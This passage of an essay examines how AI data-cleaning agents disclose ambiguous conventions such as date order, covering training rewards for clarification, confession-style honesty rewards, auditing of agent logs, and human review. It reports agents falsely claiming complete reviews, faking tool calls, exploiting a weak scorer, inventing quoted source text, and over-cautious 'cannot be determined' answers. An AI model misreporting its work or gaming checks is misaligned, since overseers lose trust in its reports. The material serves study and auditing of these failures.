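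They tested a model with seven billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 1,952 questions about financial tables and text. The results below show what each reward contributed.

| Rewards used in training | Asked on ambiguous requests | Asked on clear requests | Answer score (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Plus information gain | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
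| Plus bonus for timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| Plus both | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Prompting did much worse. Before training, when a prompt let the model choose between asking and answering, it asked a question in response to 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. Training the model to imitate good conversations improved its answers, but the trained model never asked a question.

The trained model still asked too often. Only about 16% of requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so at these rates it would ask about 36 questions per 100 requests, 22 of them about clear requests. It asked for clarification less often on general-knowledge questions from two datasets it had not trained on (5.6% and 9.4% of them). Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

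*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate model to ask questions on behalf of an agent. The tests simulate customer service for a shop and an airline, with customers who give vague instructions. After each action by the agent, this model either asks the customer a question or stays silent. Its reward is the change in the probability it assigns to the customer's true goal, averaged over the words of that goal. The reward is zero for silence and can be negative for a distracting question.

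A simulated customer who reveals everything in response to any question would make this reward easy to exploit, so Deng and colleagues trained the model with one who gave out information only in response to specific, relevant questions. The trained model asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. Across five agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them. The gain was small partly because some of the agents were weak. One succeeded on only 18% of tasks even with the customer's full instructions from the start, and it reached 17.8% with questions.

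For comparison, they trained another version on a different model's ratings of question quality. It did equally well on shop tasks but succeeded on only 8% of airline tasks, compared with 14.3% without any questions. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 airline tasks, but the result is a warning against rewarding questions or caveats because they look sensible.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) focus on whether the user can answer. They removed details from reports of software bugs and trained a model, CLARITI, to ask for what a coding agent would need. The reward has four equally weighted parts, and a set of questions that fails one part earns nothing for the later ones:

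1. The bug report does not already contain the answers.
2. The questions differ from each other and from those asked about other bugs.
3. The original report contains the answers, so the person who wrote it could presumably supply them.
4. The questions concern information that tends to help agents fix bugs, such as error messages.

The coding agent fixed 22.4% of 250 bugs without any questions and 36.8% with CLARITI's questions. With GPT-5's questions it fixed 35.6%, only three fewer bugs than with CLARITI's, but GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions per bug while CLARITI asked 3.0. When CLARITI was trained without the third part of the reward, the agent fixed only 24.4%, so questions that users couldn't answer barely helped. Even after the full training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions counted as answerable.

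The second part of the reward was added because early versions of the model had learned templates, such as asking for software versions whatever the bug was. A disclosure can also become a template. If a reward only checks that an agent mentions uncertainty, the agent can earn it by adding the same sentence about dates to every report.

All three methods deal with ambiguous requests and use a simulated user who has the missing information. If the user doesn't know how a supplier writes dates, the reply "I don't know" produces little or no information gain, so the agent learns that the question wasn't worth asking. That may be true, but the agent still needs to learn to disclose the ambiguity afterwards, and none of the methods rewards it for doing so.

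### Rewarding an honest account

OpenAI has tried rewarding honesty separately from task performance. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession" that lists what the answer was supposed to achieve, explains whether it did, and mentions any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.

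A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer, so the model is not penalized for reporting a fault. In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put false word counts after its sentences, then reported in the confession that it had not met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, including those where the model followed instructions. If it had broken instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have concealed or missed 11% of the violations.

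In another experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak model to score both the answers and the confessions. The answers increasingly exploited the scorer's mistakes, but the confessions became more accurate. OpenAI suggests this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that satisfies a judge.

Confessions could help an agent that considers both date orders but reports only one. The request for ambiguities would give it a place and a reason to mention the other order without making the main answer longer. But OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions occurred when the model was confused, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because it didn't realise it had made a mistake. An agent that never thought of day-first dates could therefore leave the ambiguity out of an honest confession.

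The reward also favours reporting uncertainties, and OpenAI mentions no penalty for reporting trivial ones. A confession that lists forty possible problems with a spreadsheet might score well but be of little use to a manager. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and did the training only on a small scale.

### A reward for files with no right answer

An agent can learn to disclose an unresolvable ambiguity only if its trainers can score the disclosure without knowing which reading is correct. Trainers could use the matched files proposed earlier for testing agents. Each pair contains an ambiguous file and a resolved version that differs in one clue, such as an invoice dated 17/08/2026 instead of 07/08/2026. The agent is asked for quarterly sales in both cases.

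| What the agent reports | Ambiguous file | Resolved twin |
|---|---|---|
| Both sets of totals, naming the date column and the two orders | +1 | −1 |
| One set of totals, with no warning about dates | −1 | +1 if right, −1 if wrong |
| One set of totals, with a vague caveat | −1 | −1 |

Suppose an agent makes the specific disclosure on a share *a* of the ambiguous files and a share *b* of the twins. On the rest it gives one set of totals, which is always right for the twins. Its average reward per pair is

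(2*a* − 1) + (1 − 2*b*) = 2(*a* − *b*)

An agent scores zero if it always discloses, never discloses, or decides at random. It can score higher only by telling the two files apart. An agent that adds a vague caveat to every file scores −2. If half the twins are day-first and half month-first, an agent that silently reads every date as month-first scores −1, because it gets half the twins wrong.

The reward also encourages careful reading. If the clue is in row 5,000, an agent that looks at only the first twenty rows sees the same data in both files and can't earn more than zero on average.

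The program that generates the files can also do the scoring. It can calculate the totals under both orders and compare them with a machine-readable record from the agent, like the JSON example given earlier. The amounts differ from file to file, so the agent can't earn the reward without running both calculations. Following OpenAI's approach, trainers could score this record separately from the table and its message, so that training doesn't force a trade-off between a useful reply and a complete one.

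### Catching boilerplate and invented doubts

Trainers could test for boilerplate by checking whether a disclosure would still be true of a different file. "Some dates may be ambiguous" is true of any file with ambiguous dates, so the reader learns nothing specific about this one. A disclosure that gives first-quarter sales as either 500 or 700 would be false for almost every other file. This test is better than comparing wording, because honest disclosures about the same problem will often use the same words.

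An invented doubt is harder to catch when it is specific. An agent might report totals for both date orders for a file that contains 17/08/2026, although that date rules out the month-first order. The twins penalise this directly. But an agent that has learned not to invent doubts about dates might start inventing them about columns the program doesn't check, such as the currency of amounts labelled "EUR".

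The program could therefore test every doubt the agent raises by rerunning the calculation under the alternative the agent suggests. It would use the materiality test for grading, deducting points if the alternative contradicts the file or leaves the result unchanged. As in the proposed test, some requests should be for the annual total, which date order doesn't affect.

Sometimes the agent will notice a real ambiguity that the trainers overlooked, such as whether the amounts include tax. Automatically penalising it for raising that doubt would train it not to report real ambiguities. People should review a sample of the doubts that were penalised and correct the scoring when the agent was right.

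When few files are ambiguous, false alarms can outnumber useful warnings. Training should therefore include many ordinary files, and the final test should mix ordinary and ambiguous files in realistic proportions.

The agent might also learn to recognise the training files rather than ambiguity. Testers should therefore use types of convention that the agent wasn't trained on. For example, they could train it on dates and text encodings and test it on units. They should also include files whose documentation is wrong, since Haiku and Sonnet almost never reported that problem.

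Pairs of this kind cover only cases in which the evidence either shows which convention applies or gives no help at all. The four invoices fall between these, since the evidence favoured month-first by nine to one. Whether an agent should report one reading or both in such a case depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so trainers would still have to choose a penalty. The scheme is also untested, and agents may exploit it in ways that are hard to foresee.

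### Reports on recent models

According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, early testers found that the model was more likely than earlier ones to flag uncertainties about its work. In Anthropic's own tests, it was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its code unmentioned. This is encouraging, but a model can usually discover a flaw in code by rereading or running it. Code that assumes an ambiguous date is written month-first will run without error even if that assumption is wrong.

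A more cautious model can also report ambiguity where there is none. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* discusses a standard bias test from the system card, the developer's report on the model's safety tests. On questions that the text answered, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% to 72% over recent versions. Opus 4.8's wrong answers to these questions were nearly always that the answer could not be determined, even when the text stated it plainly. Anthropic regards this as harmless over-caution, which may be true in a bias test. In data cleaning, the same habit would lead an agent to ask about date order in a file that contains 17/04/2026, even though 17 can only be the day.

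The bias test and the code tests measure different things, so they don't show that training Opus 4.8 to admit flaws caused the unnecessary doubts. They are still a reason for developers to report both rates.

The next generation seems to have improved further in describing its own work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's guide to the system card for those models, reports that 4.6% of Claude Fable 5's summaries of its coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training for honesty. Anthropic has since released newer models.

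A truthful summary of coding work can still omit a convention the agent assumed. An agent could truthfully write that it had standardised four dates, calculated the quarterly totals and checked that the script ran without errors, and the manager would still not know that first-quarter sales might be 700.

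## Can the disclosures be audited?

A manager who reads that the agent interpreted a supplier's dates as month-first has only the agent's word for it. An auditor, who may be a colleague, a program or another agent, can check whether each stated assumption matches the code that ran, whether the agent left any out, and whether each one changed the result.

A disclosure can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose the agent reports that it set `DATE_ORDER` to `MDY`, but the script ignores that setting and loads the four invoices with DuckDB, which reads them day-first. The statement is false, and first-quarter sales come out as 700 instead of 500. If the statement about dates is true, but the agent also treated every amount as dollars without evidence and didn't mention it, an auditor who checks only what the agent wrote will miss the currency assumption. If the user wanted only the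 annual total, even a true and complete warning about date order would be over-flagging.

### Agents' accounts of their own work

Agents often misreport what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sets of files to review, such as the code for a payments service before its release, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. They compared each report with the record of the agent's tool calls. A file counted as seen if the agent had seen even one distinctive line of it, yet in 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one file. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent falsely claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap.

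Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted to gaps missed even more (76.8%), but their readers at least knew the review was incomplete.

The rates come from file reviews designed to demand thoroughness, so they may not hold for data cleaning. But if an agent writes "I checked the whole column for day numbers above 12", an auditor can test that claim in the same way, by looking at which rows the code read.

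The software around the agent should keep this record, because an agent could falsify its own. Smyth and colleagues cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which investigated an incident where agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. An agent cleaning a spreadsheet has much less reason to fake them, but it takes little effort to keep the log where the agent can't edit it.

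### Comparing the statement with the query

*Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a standard for the record, or trace, behind an answer. The trace should state the computation explicitly, be executable, use only tables and columns that exist, and perform the operations the user asked for. It should also give the same result when rerun, agree with the final answer, and be open to inspection.

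To make its disclosures checkable, the agent first writes an *execution contract*, a short structured record of the tables, filters, groupings and assumptions it intends to use in its query. A program can then compare the contract with the query. If the contract excludes trial customers but the query has no such filter, the program reports a mismatch.

Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 database questions with three prompts. The first asked for only a query, the second for a plain-language summary and then a query, and the third for a contract and then a query. With the summary, 83 queries ran, but only 67 outputs were consistent with both the summary and the final answer, so the model's account did not match its computation in at least 16 cases. With the contract, both figures were 82, although Dutta and Moharir also mention contracts that did not match their queries. This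 is weak evidence that structured statements are more accurate, but a program can check them more easily than prose.

Traces failed the checks for 11 of the 20 correct answers with the query alone, 13 of 22 with the summary, and 11 of 24 with the contract. These samples are too small to show which prompt is best. The rates also overstate how often the computation was wrong, because the checker compares each query with a reference query and can reject a valid one written differently.

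A correct answer can come from a wrong computation. An agent that misreads the date order of the four invoices will still report the correct third-quarter total of 400, so an auditor who checks only that figure can't tell whether the agent read the dates correctly.

A sound trace doesn't show that the convention is right either. The contract and the code can agree on putting the month first even if the supplier writes the day first. In the experiment, the reference query supplied the correct interpretation, but an auditor of the invoice file has no such reference.

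Dutta and Moharir recommend that an agent normally write its contract before it looks at data values, so that it can't adjust the plan to suit the result, but they did not test this. A strict version of this rule would be self-defeating for dates, because the agent has to read the column to see whether it contains a date like 17/04/2026. They allow exceptions if the agent records why it needed to look. The agent could sensibly read the dates but commit to a day-month order before it calculates any totals.

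### Checks while the agent works

An audit can also happen during the run. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first examined 580 runs in which an earlier agent, DS-STAR, scored zero on data-analysis tasks. In 405 of them (69.8%), DS-STAR delivered a wrong result that looked normal. One task asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent combined the tables without specifying which rows belonged together, which produced a tidy table of all 25 combinations.

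Their own system, RADAR, requires the agent to work using eight types of operation, such as loading a table, inspecting a column or running a query, and to name the inputs and settings for each operation. RADAR stores these in an execution record along with what it observed, including column names and row counts, and checks later operations against the record. It didn't let the agent combine the two rankings because each had five rows and the agent had given no rule for pairing the rows.

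RADAR treats a value as absent from a column only after a complete listing of the column's values. Suppose an agent filters a table for "United States", and the rows seen so far contain only "USA" and "Canada". RADAR does not yet reject the filter, because "United States" might appear further down. To establish that a listing is complete, it counts the column's distinct non-blank values and checks that the listing contains exactly that many. Columns with too many distinct values to list are exempt from the check.

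The same rule should apply to disclosures. The agent should say how many rows it read, and the auditor should confirm the number from the record, because "No date settles the order" is a much stronger statement about all 40,000 rows than about the first twenty.

Across 1,054 tasks, silent errors fell from 405 with DS-STAR to 289 with RADAR, and runs that delivered nothing fell from 84 to 24. Part of the improvement came from RADAR's better method of finding relevant data. When Yan and colleagues kept that method but turned off the checks and repairs, RADAR made 377 silent errors, so the checks and repairs also reduced silent errors substantially.

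The checks helped least with the most common error, choosing the wrong scope or data. This affected 17.6% of DS-STAR's delivered results and 15.6% of RADAR's. Errors in transforming data fell much more, from 12.4% to 3.7%. Yan and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they deliberately leave interpretation to the agent. A check can reject a choice only if something in the record contradicts it, and a query for the wrong year's sales runs without error if the table includes that year. Scope and selection errors therefore made up about 56% of RADAR's silent errors, compared with 42% of DS-STAR's.

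Date order is a similar problem. All four invoices have valid dates under both conventions, so RADAR would have nothing to reject.

### What a planted failure can prove

*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes a model that gave correct datasheet values for an electronic component without opening the datasheet. A setting meant to keep its answers in a fixed format had stopped it from calling any tools, and it invented the source text it quoted. The usual score compares the extracted value with the datasheet, so it counted this as a success. A person found the problem by reading the tool-call log.

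Ye and Lin then wrote a detector with two rules. It flags a correct answer if the agent never called a tool for navigating the datasheet, or if it navigated but never searched the text or extracted a table. To test the detector, they planted 50 failures by withholding the tools that one rule or the other looks for. The detector caught all 50, but Ye and Lin acknowledge that this test design almost guaranteed that result. It is more informative that the detector flagged none of 207 normal runs. However, those runs cover only 25 facts, so the detector could still raise false alarms on up to about 11% of facts.

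In a harder test, every tool still worked, but the agents received either nothing or the contents of a different component's datasheet. They answered in eight of 100 runs, and all eight answers were wrong. Six were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. The two rules can't catch these errors because the agents made all the expected calls. Another check searched the correct datasheet for the text the agent had quoted. It flagged all 11 runs in which the agent received the wrong datasheet and quoted text, including five in which the agent declined to answer.

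A log showing that an agent opened the data dictionary is poor evidence that the dictionary resolved the ambiguity. The auditor should ask for the sentence the agent relied on, find it in the document, and check whether it supports the decision. In Fadlallah's tests, even the agents with citation checks cited sources that supported individual decisions only weakly.

### Finding assumptions that nobody stated

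The main limit of an agent's log is that the agent can explain only the choices it knew it was making. If pandas read the invoice dates month-first by default and the agent never thought of another order, the log will contain the command that loaded the file but no entry about date order. Someone who knows pandas' defaults could work out the order from the command, but anyone else needs a test that doesn't depend on the agent's account.

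The simplest audit compares the source with the output, cell by cell. A program matches the rows, works out which convention would turn each original value into the cleaned one, and looks for other conventions that would also fit the whole column.

| Source | Output | Convention the agent used | What else might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 04/03/2026 | 2026-04-03 | Month first | Day first |
| Byte 164 | € | ISO 8859-15 | ISO 8859-1, with a generic currency sign |
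| 1:30 on 4 November 2018, New York | 06:30 UTC | Standard time | Daylight time, which gives 05:30 UTC |
| -99 in a column of balances | Blank | Missing-value code | An overdraft of 99 |
| 170 in "weight" | 170 in "weight_kg" | Kilograms | Pounds |

The auditor has found an undisclosed assumption if another convention fits the data, the documentation doesn't rule it out, and the agent's disclosure doesn't mention it. The comparison would also expose the false statement about `DATE_ORDER`, because the output would contain 4 March where the agent claimed to have read 3 April.

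The test catches the agent's assumption that the weights are in kilograms only because the agent renamed the column. The number hasn't changed. If the agent had kept the name "weight" and treated the values as kilograms in a later formula, the comparison would have found nothing. The auditor therefore has to follow each column into the calculations that use it. The program also checks only for the conventions that its author included.

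The auditor can then rerun the work under another convention, which is the materiality test described earlier. The rerun should start from the raw file. An auditor may also know about uses the agent doesn't, such as a colleague's list of overdue invoices, and can test those too. If changing `DATE_ORDER` leaves every date in the output the same, even though the file contains 04/03/2026, the code isn't using the setting.

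An auditor can estimate how many assumptions an agent misses by planting ambiguous columns in copies of real files. The auditor can also add matching columns with the ambiguity resolved, as proposed earlier, to check for false alarms. Suppose the agent flags 30 of 50 planted ambiguities, or 60%, and also reports 12 genuine ones. If it is equally good at spotting planted and genuine ambiguities, the files contained about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 genuine ones, and the agent missed about eight.

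This estimate depends on which columns the auditor plants. If they contain the same ambiguities that the agent's instructions tell it to look for, the agent will do well for much the same reason as Ye and Lin's detector. Somebody who hasn't seen those instructions should choose the columns, preferably basing them on ambiguities that have caused trouble before. Even an agent that flags all 50 could still miss up to about 6% of similar cases.

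### When repeated runs agree

Running an agent several times and comparing the results can fail to reveal hidden assumptions, as *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) shows. In that study, four models attempted each of 50 software repairs five times. GPT-5 submitted a repair in every run, but on 19 of the 50 tasks all five repairs failed the project's tests.

The failed repairs often had the same cause. In one task, a program converted a table column to a different type when it shouldn't have, and the right repair was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet instead treated the task as adding a warning about the conversion. GPT-5 made the same mistake in all of its runs.

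Mehta measured how similar the five failed repairs were on such tasks. For GPT-5, the average textual overlap was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.01 for repairs from different tasks. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because two attempts at the same bug usually edit the same part of the program. But for nearly every task, a model's five runs either all succeeded or all failed, which is further evidence that the failures were not random.

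Repeated runs help only to the extent that their errors are independent. If each run had an independent 10% chance of reading the dates the wrong way round, all five would make that mistake in only one of every 100,000 files. If all five accept the same library's default, the chance that they are all wrong is still 10%.

Asking for an explanation first did not solve the problem. A model that has misunderstood the task can still describe its mistaken understanding clearly. When Mehta told Claude and GPT-5 to state their understanding of the bug before editing any code, Claude's success rate went from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%.

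An auditor should therefore change something between runs. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a well-known collection of time-series datasets, had Claude Opus and GPT Astra independently rederive every verdict from the records. A third agent compared their results, and the human authors decided every verdict where the two models disagreed or the third agent had low confidence. This focuses human review on the doubtful cases, but an error that both models make confidently can still go undetected. In Mehta's study, all four models failed the same eight tasks in every run.

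For dates, switching software may be more useful than switching models. Loading the four invoices in both pandas and DuckDB gives two different sets of quarterly totals, even if no agent has noticed the ambiguity.

### What human reviewers can see

Many users can't easily read the code that cleaned their data. Xu and colleagues tested an alternative, a visual workflow with a card for each step, on 16 people with experience of data preparation. Each person judged whether six procedures were correct, three shown as code and three as workflows. They were right 72.9% of the time with code and 85.4% with the workflow. Nine of the 16 preferred the workflow and four preferred code.

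Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and it is weaker than the percentages make it look. Each format had 48 judgements, and the difference between formats was only six judgements, which could easily be chance. Four of the six procedures were wrong, so someone who rejected every procedure would have scored 67%, not much worse than the people who read code.

A workflow can also misrepresent the code. When Xu and colleagues gave models correct code to translate into workflows, the best model succeeded on only 67.7% of tasks. Most of the incorrect workflows would not run, so they were easy to notice. For the rest, a program can run both the code and the workflow and compare their outputs before a reviewer sees the workflow. A harder problem is that the workflows put complicated steps, including custom date handling, in a box of ordinary code, so the step containing the assumption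 may be the one the workflow doesn't explain.

Dataloom, a system by van Renen and colleagues, works on one column at a time. Before making a change, it shows the user sample values as they are now and as they would be afterward. Where possible, the sample includes both values the code alters and values it leaves alone. The user then approves or rejects the change. Van Renen and colleagues report no test of whether users catch mistakes this way.

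Samples should work well for visible damage. A geneticist who saw SEPT2 become 2-Sep would reject the change. But a manager who sees 04/03/2026 become 2026-04-03 will probably approve it, because it looks like a successful conversion. The sample would be more useful if it also showed the other reading, 2026-03-04, and its effect on the totals. The system should also choose the rows deliberately. Of the four invoices, only the one for 200 changes quarter, and a random sample of two rows would miss it half the time.

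### Standards and legal rules for records

An auditor can work faster if different tools keep records in the same form. The main standard is W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model for describing where something came from. It has three core types. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing data, defines an *entity* as a physical, digital or conceptual thing, such as a file, and an *activity* as something that happens over a period of time, such as a data-cleaning step. The third type, an *agent*, is a person or program responsible for an activity.

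In PROV-N, the standard's human-readable notation, part of the record for the four invoices might look like this:

```
entity(ex:invoices_raw)
entity(ex:invoices_clean)
activity(ex:parse_dates, [ex:date_order="MDY", ex:also_possible="DMY"])
used(ex:parse_dates, ex:invoices_raw, -)
wasGeneratedBy(ex:invoices_clean, ex:parse_dates, -)
```

The last two lines connect the clean file to the step that produced it and to the raw file that the step used. PROV allows extra details in square brackets, but it has no standard term for an assumption or for a reading the agent rejected. The label `also_possible` is made up for this example, and a program written by somebody else could not interpret it. A shared vocabulary for conventions and their alternatives would be a useful addition.

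*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the standard to cover AI agents' prompts, responses and decisions. *LEDGER* (2026) presents a tool that links the claims in an agent's final report to the evidence behind them. In its data-analysis example, a reviewer can follow a claimed daily pattern back through a plot and an hourly summary table to the source data. These links make a suspected error easier to trace, but they can all be correct even when the analysis started from a misread date.

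These records are not yet dependable enough to rely on alone. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that tests the whole chain from source to answer. The systems it reviewed also did not establish that anyone could detect an altered record.

Legal requirements are narrower. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires automatic event logging only in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Cleaning a sales ledger would not normally qualify. The US Food and Drug Administration's rule 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that drug and device makers have to keep. It requires time-stamped audit trails and prohibits changes that obscure earlier entries, so an agent working on those records could not replace 04/03/2026 with 2026-04-03 without preserving the original entry. Neither rule requires an agent to list the other ways it could have read a value.

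### A trial of whether audits reduce harm

Better records and fewer benchmark errors don't necessarily mean less harm. Yan and colleagues counted wrong answers to test questions, and Xu and colleagues measured whether people could judge a procedure, but neither study examined whether an error led to a decision that somebody acted on. An audit could even do harm if a manager stops looking for mistakes in a table because it has been audited.

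A convincing trial would use real files whose correct conventions the researchers had confirmed with the suppliers but withheld from everyone else. The researchers would randomly assign each file to one of three groups. In the first, the user would get the table and the agent's disclosure. In the second, the user would also get the full log. In the third, an auditor would compare the cells and rerun the work under other conventions before the user saw the table. Users would make their normal decisions, such as setting a budget or approving payments. The researchers would calculate what each wrong decision would have cost, and would have to intervene before any money moved.

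The main outcome should be that cost, including losses to people who never saw the table, plus the time spent on audits, the delays, and the burden of false alarms. If the third group did better than the second, the tests would have helped beyond what the log provided. If the second did no better than the first, users probably didn't read the log.

The trial would have to be large because serious errors are rare. If 5% of files led to a wrong decision without an audit and auditing halved that rate, the researchers would need about 900 files in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. About 80 per group would be enough if they used mostly ambiguous files and auditing cut wrong decisions from 40% to 20%. But they would learn little about the burden of auditing ordinary files, so they would also need a second sample with a realistic mix of files.
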